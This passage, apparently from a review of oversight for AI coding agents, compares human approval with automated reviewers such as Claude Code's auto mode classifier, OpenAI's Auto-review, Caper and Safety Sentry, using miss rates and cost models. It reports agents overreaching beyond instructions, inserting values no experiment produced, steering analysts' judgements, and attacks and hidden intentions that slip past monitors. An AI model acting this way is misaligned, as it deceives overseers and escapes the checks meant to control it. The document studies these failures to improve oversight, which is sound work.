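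The number of interventions is also uncertain. The results table gives 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, but the text gives 19 and 29. CoPilot could also pause when its confidence was low, and these pauses may account for its extra 13 interventions, though Liu and colleagues don't say so. If the correct number is 6, CoPilot did better than Thorough with less input, but if it is 19, CoPilot had more than twice as much input as Thorough, which could explain part of its lead.

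It is also unclear why approving more steps would do harm. Liu and colleagues say that every mode received the same input at the stages it covered. Step-by-Step covered all six of CoPilot's stages, so it should have had the same advice plus approvals elsewhere. They suggest that the extra approvals added noise, but a bare approval gives the system almost no information. An appendix describes the Step-by-Step input as mostly approvals, so the system may have received less advice at the important stages than in CoPilot mode. In that case, the content of the input mattered as well as its placement.

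The appendices also show that the human input consisted of expert interventions scripted in advance, with no live person taking part. A script doesn't get tired after repeated prompts or rush an approval, so the experiment can't show how people would perform in any of these modes. If anything, it probably overstates how well approval at every step works, because that mode demands the most attention.

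An agent can also sway the people who review it live. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports an experiment in which 50 analysts worked with Claude Code on a question about a farm advice programme. For each of four decisions about method, the researchers had told the agent to favour one of two reasonable options, picked at random. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% or so expected if the agent had no influence. Ghanem wants approvers to form a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, but this may protect them only partly. When the agent argued against a preference that analysts had already stated, 60% of them switched.

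Finally, *AutoResearchClaw* measured the quality of papers, not harm. Its experiments ran in isolated containers with no network access, so the agents had little chance to damage anything. The best points for human review may be different when the goal is to prevent harm. For the shop, reviewing the diagnosis might improve the result most, but the best time to prevent harm is just before a change to the order database.

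#### Removing the verification gate

Liu and colleagues also tested the system without one of its automatic checks. Normally the system records every number the experiments produce and rejects a paper if its main sections contain a result that isn't in the record. The researchers removed this check in the fully automatic mode, ran each of the ten topics three times and kept the best paper for each.

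Without the gate, accepted papers rose from three to five, but when the researchers inspected the five by hand, they found that three contained values no experiment had produced. At most two were therefore sound, compared with three accepted papers when the gate was in place. A deployer who tracked only the acceptance rate would have removed the gate. However, the gate passed the paper with eight identical zeros, because the zeros were real measurements. It checked only where the numbers came from, and making them meaningful took human guidance about the design.

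### Standing rules and the habit of asking

Yan tested three oversight arrangements with 113 participants who had no software background. Each participant supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved actions one at a time, a second had a model review them, and a third wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

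The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the saving in total time was too uncertain to rely on once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules. The share of excessive actions stopped was also 20.1 percentage points lower than when every action needed approval, with an uncertainty range of 8.1 to 32.1 points.

Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent acted. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group, participants explicitly approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Fewer prompts did not make people more careful with those that remained. The three arrangements differed in several ways, so Yan can't say which feature caused the result. Still, a deployer who offers "ask" as an easy middle option should expect most users to choose it.

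### What experienced users do

In everyday use, people choose their own mode and change it over time. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user, so it can include many tool calls. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

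The agent also stopped by itself. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Using its own model to sort the reasons, Anthropic found these to be the most common:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or corrections | 32% |
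| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Most of the agent's stops were therefore about getting the work right, and only about one in nine sought permission for an action. Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, so frequent asking doesn't by itself show that an agent is safe.

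#### Better supervision or more trust

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each step and experienced users let the agent work but step in when something goes wrong. The *Singapore Consensus* takes a similar view. This interpretation is plausible, since people who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt more.

But the interruption rate could rise even if users pay no more attention. A user who is asked to approve every action can correct the agent by refusing. With auto-approval there are no prompts, so the user has to interrupt instead. The interruption rate excludes refusals, and only the two added together would show whether experienced users correct the agent more often. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input no matter who oversees them.

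The reasons for interrupting weaken the case further, because if the 32% share applies to experienced users too, they stepped in to correct or inform the agent in about three turns out of a hundred. Everyone in the sample had signed up within the previous five months, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may also have been more trusting than other users from the start.

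*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed software practitioners, who adjusted how closely they watched agents according to risk, complexity, trust and time pressure, as a sensible supervisor would. But several skipped the agent's explanations because reading them took too long, and one often approved requests without much thought when in a rush.

The Anthropic data show fairly clearly that people trusted the agent more, and less clearly that they supervised it in a new way. They don't show that supervision improved, because nobody measured whether the interruptions came at the right moments or prevented any harm. The pattern may also be specific to programming, where people can test the agent's work before releasing it. They can't do that when an agent sends emails or moves money.

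Data from Anthropic's other customers suggest that people supervise agents less as the work gets harder. A model classified 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks as having some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so a deployer who relies on it may find that people do it less on the longest tasks.

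#### The defaults have changed

When Anthropic collected these data, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the setting. Part of the rise in auto-approval may reflect users discovering that setting. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* had announced. In current versions, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode by default.

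Auto mode differs from full auto-approval because a reviewing model checks the agent's actions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that manual approval returns if the agent can't make progress after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-risk changes themselves, including any to live systems. New users now start without routine prompts and must opt in to them, so a rise in unprompted sessions since August is weak evidence of how much people trust the agent.

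## How well human and automated reviewers catch dangerous actions

Claude Code's new default moves most approval decisions from a person to a model. Whether that makes an agent safer depends on how often each kind of reviewer recognises and refuses dangerous actions. The usual measure is the miss rate, the share of dangerous actions a reviewer lets through. Published miss rates range from 24% to 86% for people and from 0.7% to 81% for automated reviewers, and much of that spread comes from differences in the test cases.

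### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that sets in when people have to answer many similar requests, is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which few people read permission screens when installing apps, and people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the wording looked familiar.

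Many people who use agents turn off the prompts that ask them to approve actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let every action run without a prompt, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The sample includes only cases where something went wrong, so it can't show how often review works.

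*Let the Agent Do It?* mentions habit and pressure to deliver, as well as fatigue, as reasons reviewers approve actions quickly. Approval prompts also often give reviewers little to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. A command such as `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but what it does depends on a script that the prompt doesn't show.

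Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. In one unsafe request, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent was about to send a file built from the raw invoices. The volunteers were split into four groups of 20, and each group saw a different display.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
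|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Giving reviewers better information more than halved their miss rate but doubled the time per decision. Most of the gain came from adding facts. Arranging those facts around the action's consequence lowered unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 points after adjustment, but the uncertainty range includes no effect. Each reviewer made only 12 decisions, so fatigue probably explains few of their misses.

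Yan's participants did about as well, stopping 59.6% of the excessive actions when they had to approve each one. They were more careful when more was at stake. While 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport, only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

In another of Yan's groups, a model cut the prompts from 18 to 10 by letting eight actions through itself. The ten it referred to the user included all seven excessive ones. Participants still approved 46% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. An automated reviewer that refers doubtful cases to a person is limited by how well that person judges them.

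### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can affect a reviewer's first decision as much as later ones, so reducing the number of approval prompts doesn't eliminate it. An approval request is a kind of recommendation, since the agent has already chosen the action.

This influence appeared in the experiment where 50 analysts mostly adopted an agent's randomly assigned preferences. Many switched when the agent argued against a preference they had already stated, but only 6% did when it agreed. Mediafax reports that 77% later reused the agent's arguments in their own explanations, while 15% said where the arguments came from. However, both options were always reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. The agent had a weaker effect on the final recommendation. TecnoAndroid's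 *Studio Anthropic* reports that 54% recommended expanding the farm programme when the agent favoured it and 36% when it didn't, and that whether the agent's overall effect was statistically significant depended on the analysis.

TecnoAndroid also describes five experiments, with 3,132 participants, that tested the effect of deliberately wrong hints from an AI. People answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. With the hints, accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. Answering questions is a different task from approving actions, but the rise in confidence is worrying for approval too, because confident reviewers have little reason to check again.

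### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic calls auto mode's reviewing model a classifier. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an action goes through these steps:

1. **Permission rules.** The software first applies the rules in the user's settings. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule lets the action run, with a few exceptions. Auto mode suspends allow rules that would permit almost any code, such as one covering every Python command, because the classifier would otherwise never review those commands.
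2. **Routine actions.** Most file reading, and edits to files in the working directory, go ahead without review. Certain protected files are an exception.
3. **First stage of the classifier.** For everything else, the model gives a single yes-or-no answer without reasoning. Its instructions are to block when in doubt.
4. **Second stage.** If the first stage flags the action, the model considers the same material again and reasons before it decides.
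5. **Refusal.** The agent receives the reason for a block, usually the name of the rule, and can look for a safer way to continue.
6. **Return to manual approval.** At three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the prompts come back until the user approves the prompted action. Users can't change either number. In a run with nobody available to answer, the action stays blocked and the agent carries on.

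The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't argue for an action. It also withholds the output of the agent's tools so that text planted in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. A separate check scans that output for attempts to take control of the agent. Without this information, the classifier can't always verify where a detail came from. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or guessed it.

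Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes soft and hard blocks. A user can override a soft block by asking for exactly the blocked action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, which overwrites the shared history of a code project, but "force-push this branch" does. Nothing the user writes in the conversation overrides a hard block. The built-in hard block covers sending code or secrets to outside destinations, and a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

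Hard blocks are still rules that a model interprets, and a deployer removes the built-in one by writing a new list without the marker for the defaults. For an action that must never happen, such as deletion in the online shop, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in centrally managed settings, which neither the model nor the user can override.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic compared the classifier with people on the same dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a custom environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run.

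The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for the cases where they disagreed make it possible to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

If testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command and either could block it, detection would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so they were weakest on the commands where a second reviewer would have been most useful.

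Human detection fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's detection rate stayed level. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even early in the session.

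### Does the result apply to real work?

Anthropic, which sells auto mode, commissioned the study. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and an engineer responsible for a live order database would probably read the prompts more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

Dangerous commands were rarer in Anthropic's test than in other experiments, which may explain part of the gap in results. Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command in a session that could contain dozens of prompts. In Yan's study, seven of 18 actions were excessive, and in the study by Hossain and colleagues, half of the requests were unsafe, so those participants had good reason to expect problems. Both studies also described the actions in ordinary language. Real dangerous commands are rare and often cryptic, so Anthropic's design is more realistic in these respects.

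#### Approval rates and allow rules

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 3% were bad. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the comparable automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex approves 99.1% of the requests it receives. The rejection rate for plans suggests that Claude Code users read them, but users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

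The settings people choose are better evidence, because they show how often users have opted out of prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed everything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or of those with a rule, so either about half or about a quarter of users had a very broad rule. 62% had either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips prompts. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff also allowed every command beginning with "python".

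For users who barely review prompts, auto mode may be an improvement even if its classifier is imperfect. Switching is riskier for someone who reads every prompt.

#### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions of ordinary use from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, and all came from accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, where a 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

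These are rates among flagged sessions, so they depend on how readily the safety systems flag each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, of which 24 caused serious harm. If the systems flagged 380 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises. The gap held at every level of severity, but both problems apply at every level.

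The tester experiment is the stronger evidence, since both reviewers judged the same commands and the gap was very large. It shows that auto mode is safer than hurried approval by people with little at stake, but not that it is safer than an engineer who reviews a few important changes a day with full information. Anthropic made the same distinction in March, when it called the switch from careful manual approval to auto mode "arguably a regression".

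### The classifier's error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for each stage of the classifier. It measured them on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its staff, 52 real actions that went beyond the agent's instructions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
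| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The classifier's second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but raises the miss rate for real overreach from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted this because interrupting one ordinary action in twelve would have brought back much of the annoyance that auto mode was meant to end.

The second rate is based on 52 cases, so its 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The cases come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, which could make the results slightly better than they would be on new cases. The rates were measured with the classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Claude Sonnet 5, and its rates may differ.

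In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as consent to a force push. Requests that leave the scope of permission unclear are therefore especially hard to judge. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on a set of such requests and found that it missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission.

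The miss rates of 17% and 81% are compatible, as Ji and colleagues note, because a miss rate depends on the mix of cases. For example, a hypothetical classifier that misses 5% of obvious dangers and 80% of ambiguous ones would miss 11% overall on a test where 8% of the cases are ambiguous (0.92 × 5% + 0.08 × 80%), which matches the tester experiment. The same classifier would miss 17% if 16% of the cases were ambiguous, matching the published rate on real overreach, and 80% if all of them were, close to the 81% published for ambiguous requests. Deployers whose staff give short, loose instructions should expect more misses than those whose staff spell out what the agent may do.

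Counts of blocked actions are harder to interpret than miss rates because they include false alarms. If false blocks occur independently in 0.4% of actions, a session of 25 harmless actions has a 1 − 0.996²⁵ = 9.5% chance of containing at least one. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block. Anthropic offers this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms could account for most of that figure.

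### Results under deliberate attack

An agent may make mistakes, and outsiders may also try to manipulate it. Apollo Research, a British safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks and shared some of them with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one caught.

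Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even without it. If repeats of the same scenario tend to end the same way, the test also amounts to 72 cases instead of 720, and zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

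The same test showed a reviewer's effect more clearly in Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automated reviewer. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer, which may perform differently.

Soon after these results appeared, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had much more success against auto mode. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that Rehberger's attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in three or four of five runs in each of three setups. Both results can be right, because a fixed set of scenarios measures how often those attacks work, whereas a researcher can keep looking for one that does. Five runs are too few for a precise rate, but they show that attacks can succeed despite the earlier result of zero in 720. The programmer Simon Willison had already asked for more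 independent confirmation of the vendor's results, although he accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions.

### OpenAI's comparable reviewer

OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, relies more heavily on a sandbox. Codex can act freely inside the sandbox, and a second model reviews only requests to act outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* notes that some requests to control other applications still go to the user.

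Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

- 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven.
- After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. OpenAI puts the overall reduction at about 200 times.

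OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic cases of overreach and 0.7% of synthetic attacks in three main categories. Comparing the 9.7% with Anthropic's 17% doesn't show which product is safer, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones. OpenAI warns that its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer. A model that deliberately hid its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or do harm inside the sandbox without any review.

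### Reviewing effects instead of commands

Automated reviewers, like people, have difficulty judging a command when they see only its text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a routine command for deleting old build files. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another it also deletes the source code. The command runs whatever instructions the project contains, so a reviewer that reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

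*Caper* first runs the command in an isolated container with no network connection. It records which files changed, whether the command read any passwords, and whether it tried to connect to the internet. A model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues compared this with auto mode on 682 tasks where an ordinary way of working could cause harm, and 102 harder tasks where the command's text didn't reveal the harm.

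| Arrangement | Harm on the 682 tasks | Harm on the 102 harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| *Caper* in place of auto mode's classifier | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| *Caper* in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% |

The researchers tested auto mode with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so its figures don't describe the product as Anthropic sells it. The row without approval comes from a different harness, so its gap from auto mode may have causes other than the lack of approval. The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, which use the same harness and the same two models and differ only in the method of review.

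The researchers also paired each of the harder tasks with a harmless one that had the same request and command. Without the record of effects, *Caper*'s reviewing model allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. With the record, it allowed harm in 7.8% and blocked 1.0%. Changing the threshold alone could not have lowered both rates. The researchers built the harder set themselves and ran each task only once, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

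Hossain and colleagues obtained a similar result by tracing where each file's contents came from. Their monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of runs in which one agent caused a prohibited effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

Running an action before approving it works only if its effects stay inside the isolated copy. The shop could test a correction to the order database this way and show an engineer which records would change. It can't test a refund or a customer email this way, so the reviewer still has to judge the request itself.

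## Approval thresholds: when an agent should stop and ask

A reviewer can stop only the actions that are sent to them for approval. Fixed rules can require approval for certain types of action, such as every change to live data. For other actions, a deployer can set an approval threshold, which is the level of estimated risk or uncertainty at which the agent must ask before acting. To choose that level, the deployer has to weigh the burden of asking against the harm it is likely to prevent.

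### When asking pays

Suppose an action has probability *p* of causing a harm of size *L*. Asking for approval imposes a burden *c*, measured in the same units, through delay and the use of the reviewer's time. The reviewer blocks a harmful action with probability *d*, the detection rate, which is one minus the miss rate.

- If the agent acts without asking, the expected cost is *pL*.
- If it asks, the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, because the reviewer misses a share 1 − *d* of harmful actions.

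Asking is cheaper when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, so the break-even probability of harm (*p*) is *c*/(*dL*). The table uses a loss (*L*) of $10,000, a cost (*c*) of $2 per question, and the detection rates (*d*) from Anthropic's experiment with professional testers.

| Reviewer | Detection rate | Asking pays if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's classifier | 89% | 0.02% |
| Testers, early in a session | 17% | 0.12% |
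| Testers, on average | 13.6% | 0.15% |
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.4% |

The classifier's true break-even point is lower still, since an automated check costs far less than $2.

The fewer dangers a reviewer catches, the riskier an action must be to justify asking. An action that isn't worth asking about can still be unsafe. For example, a 0.3% chance of $10,000 in harm is an expected loss of $30, and a reviewer who catches 5% of dangers reduces that loss by only $1.50. This is less than the $2 cost of asking, but the deployer may still want to forbid the action or find a better reviewer.

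The rule assumes that the reviewer never blocks a good action, but in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers refused between 8% and 14% of safe requests. If a reviewer refuses a share *f* of good actions and each such refusal costs *G*, asking is worthwhile only when *pdL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fG*. With *f* at 10% and *G* at $20, the extra term is about $2, and every break-even probability in the table roughly doubles.

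It also assumes that a refusal prevents the whole loss, that the deployer knows *p* and *L*, and that the reviewer spots every kind of danger equally well. Average cost is the wrong measure for a loss that would end the business, and a policy constraint controls that risk better than a threshold does.

### Why frequent asking can defeat itself

So far *d* has been fixed, but the testers' detection rate fell as the prompts accumulated. For an action with a 0.2% chance of harm, asking early in a session prevents an expected $3.40 of harm, which justifies the $2 it costs to ask. After 50 prompts, the same question prevents an expected $1 of harm, which is less than the cost of asking.

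Each question may therefore increase expected losses by making the reviewer worse at answering later ones. If the decline is steady, the drop from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts is about 0.24 percentage points per prompt. Suppose 100 actions remain to be reviewed, each with a 0.1% chance of a $10,000 loss, for a total expected loss of $1,000. Lowering detection by 0.24 points across all of them adds $2.40 of expected harm, more than the direct cost of the question.

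Asking for approval less often can catch more harmful actions. A tired reviewer who sees every action catches 5% of the harmful ones, while a fresh reviewer who sees only a selection catches 17% of the harmful ones in it. The fresh reviewer catches more overall if the selection contains at least 30% of all harmful actions, which any reasonable way of ranking risk should achieve. This assumes that fatigue caused the testers' decline, which remains uncertain.

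Other work supports this, though much of it assumes reviewer fatigue rather than measuring it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that safety peaks when the agent asks about only some actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates ten-task sessions in which each prompt makes the next approval more likely. Even so, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the agent asked about everything, compared with 62% when it asked about nothing. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue.

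*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% approved more over time and 35% approved less. Better code could explain some of the increase, but the paper's analysis of reviewers' comments suggests habit was a more likely cause than justified trust.

### Safety Sentry: execute, ask or refuse

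To apply the rule, a deployer needs an estimate of each action's risk. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a small guard model of the same name that provides this estimate by choosing between three responses. The model should ask when a user could properly authorise the action but something is missing or doubtful, as with an $18,000 payment based on hearsay. It should refuse when no authorisation would make the action acceptable, as with cancelling an invoice to hide it from a report on overdue accounts.

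The guard reads the task, the earlier steps, the proposed action and any stored preferences of the user. It writes a short piece of reasoning and then gives a probability to each response: *p*(execute), *p*(ask) and *p*(refuse). The software turns these into a decision:

1. If *p*(refuse) is at least as high as each of the others, it refuses.
2. Otherwise it calculates *q* = *p*(execute) / (*p*(execute) + *p*(ask)).
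3. If *q* is at or above the threshold, it lets the action run. If not, it asks.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for execute, 0.3 for ask and 0.2 for refuse. Refusal isn't the most likely response, so *q* = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625. The agent asks if the threshold is 0.68 and acts if it is 0.6. Because this threshold applies to confidence that the action is fine, raising it makes the agent ask more often, whereas raising a threshold on risk makes it ask less often.

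The guard refuses actions before the threshold is applied, so a deployer who lowers the threshold to cut the number of prompts can't release an action that the guard would have refused. A user can't approve such an action out of habit either, because no prompt appears.

However, the formula ignores the probability of refusal whenever refusal is not the most likely response. If the guard assigns probabilities of 0.55 to acting, 0.05 to asking and 0.40 to refusing, *q* is 0.92, so the action runs even at a strict threshold of 0.9. *CATWAY* (2026), which makes the same three-way choice for robots, keeps every probability in the comparison and weights each by how bad the corresponding mistake would be. In its example, acting beats asking only if the probability that nothing is wrong exceeds a weighted sum of the probabilities of three kinds of problem, with weights of 5, 2 and 18. A chance of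 just over 5% of the worst problem is therefore enough to stop the robot from acting without asking. Safety Sentry's deployers could get some of this protection by adding a rule to ask whenever *p*(refuse) exceeds a small limit.

#### Data and error rates

Chen and colleagues trained and tested the guard on 9,203 proposed actions. About half came from agents working in eight real office applications filled with invented content, and the rest from five public benchmarks. Two language models independently labelled each action using a list of 14 patterns. The researchers settled the models' disagreements and checked all 1,436 actions in the test set, for which they report 92% human agreement.

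That means the right answer is disputable in roughly one case in twelve, which is more than the guard's error rates. Such disagreement is normal. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers who labelled the risk of 125 agent actions reached a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In the results, over-asking is the share of actions that the agent asked about when it should have run them without asking. Under-asking is the share that it ran when it should have asked first.

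| Test | Threshold | Over-asking | Under-asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 0.68 | 5.05% | 4.96% |
| Main test set | 0.65 | 4.63% | 5.12% |
| Email service absent from training | 0.68 | 16.49% | 7.69% |
| Email service absent from training | 0.65 | 13.95% | 9.68% |

The researchers found the 0.68 threshold by trying values on the test set, which can make the result look better than it is. In a separate run, they chose 0.65 using data set aside for this purpose. The error rates were similar, which suggests that tuning on the test set inflated the result only slightly.

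The guard has three operating points. The autonomous point keeps over-asking at or below 5%, the conservative point keeps under-asking at or below 5%, and the balanced point, at 0.68, minimises the sum of the two. The balanced point already meets the conservative condition and misses the autonomous one by 0.05 points, so these definitions barely distinguish the three. The guard refused 92.68% of the actions it should have refused, and moving the threshold doesn't change that figure.

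The balanced threshold, which treats a needless question and a missed one as equally bad, was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database tool and 0.38 for a ticketing system. Chen and colleagues interpret this as higher-risk services ending up with more cautious settings, but the balanced threshold doesn't account for how much harm a leaked password would do. The differences reflect where the guard's scores fall on each service. A deployer who included the losses in the cost rule would probably set the password manager's threshold above 0.78.

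#### How far to trust the figures

The unseen email service provided only 198 actions. An under-asking rate of 7.69% is consistent with three errors in 39 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 21%. Safety Sentry was right on 85.4% of the actions, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the general models, which had no special training for the task. This comparison is a little uncertain, because the two may not have been scored against the same labels. The percentages reported for Safety Sentry imply that 97 actions should have run, while Claude's imply 78.

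The under-asking rate also varied on the main test set. When the researchers retrained the same design for another experiment, the new version under-asked 16.0% of the time, three times the headline rate. Across four agent set-ups, the rate ranged from 5.5% to 14.7%, and the highest was from the set-up that had produced the training data. A deployer would need to measure the rate on their own agent before relying on it.

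Some errors score too high for a practical threshold to catch. In one case, an agent wanted to give a colleague administrator rights because a forwarded message reported that a superior had agreed. The guard assigned 0.892 to execution and 0.073 to asking, so *q* was 0.92. A threshold high enough to catch this would also hold back many harmless actions.

A question was needed in 34% of the test cases, which is more often than in ordinary work. Suppose that of 1,000 actions in the online shop, 980 are harmless, 15 need a question and five should be refused. At the balanced point, the guard would ask about 49 of the harmless actions and 14 of the doubtful ones. Nearly four in five prompts would be needless, and the engineer would soon learn to approve them without reading.

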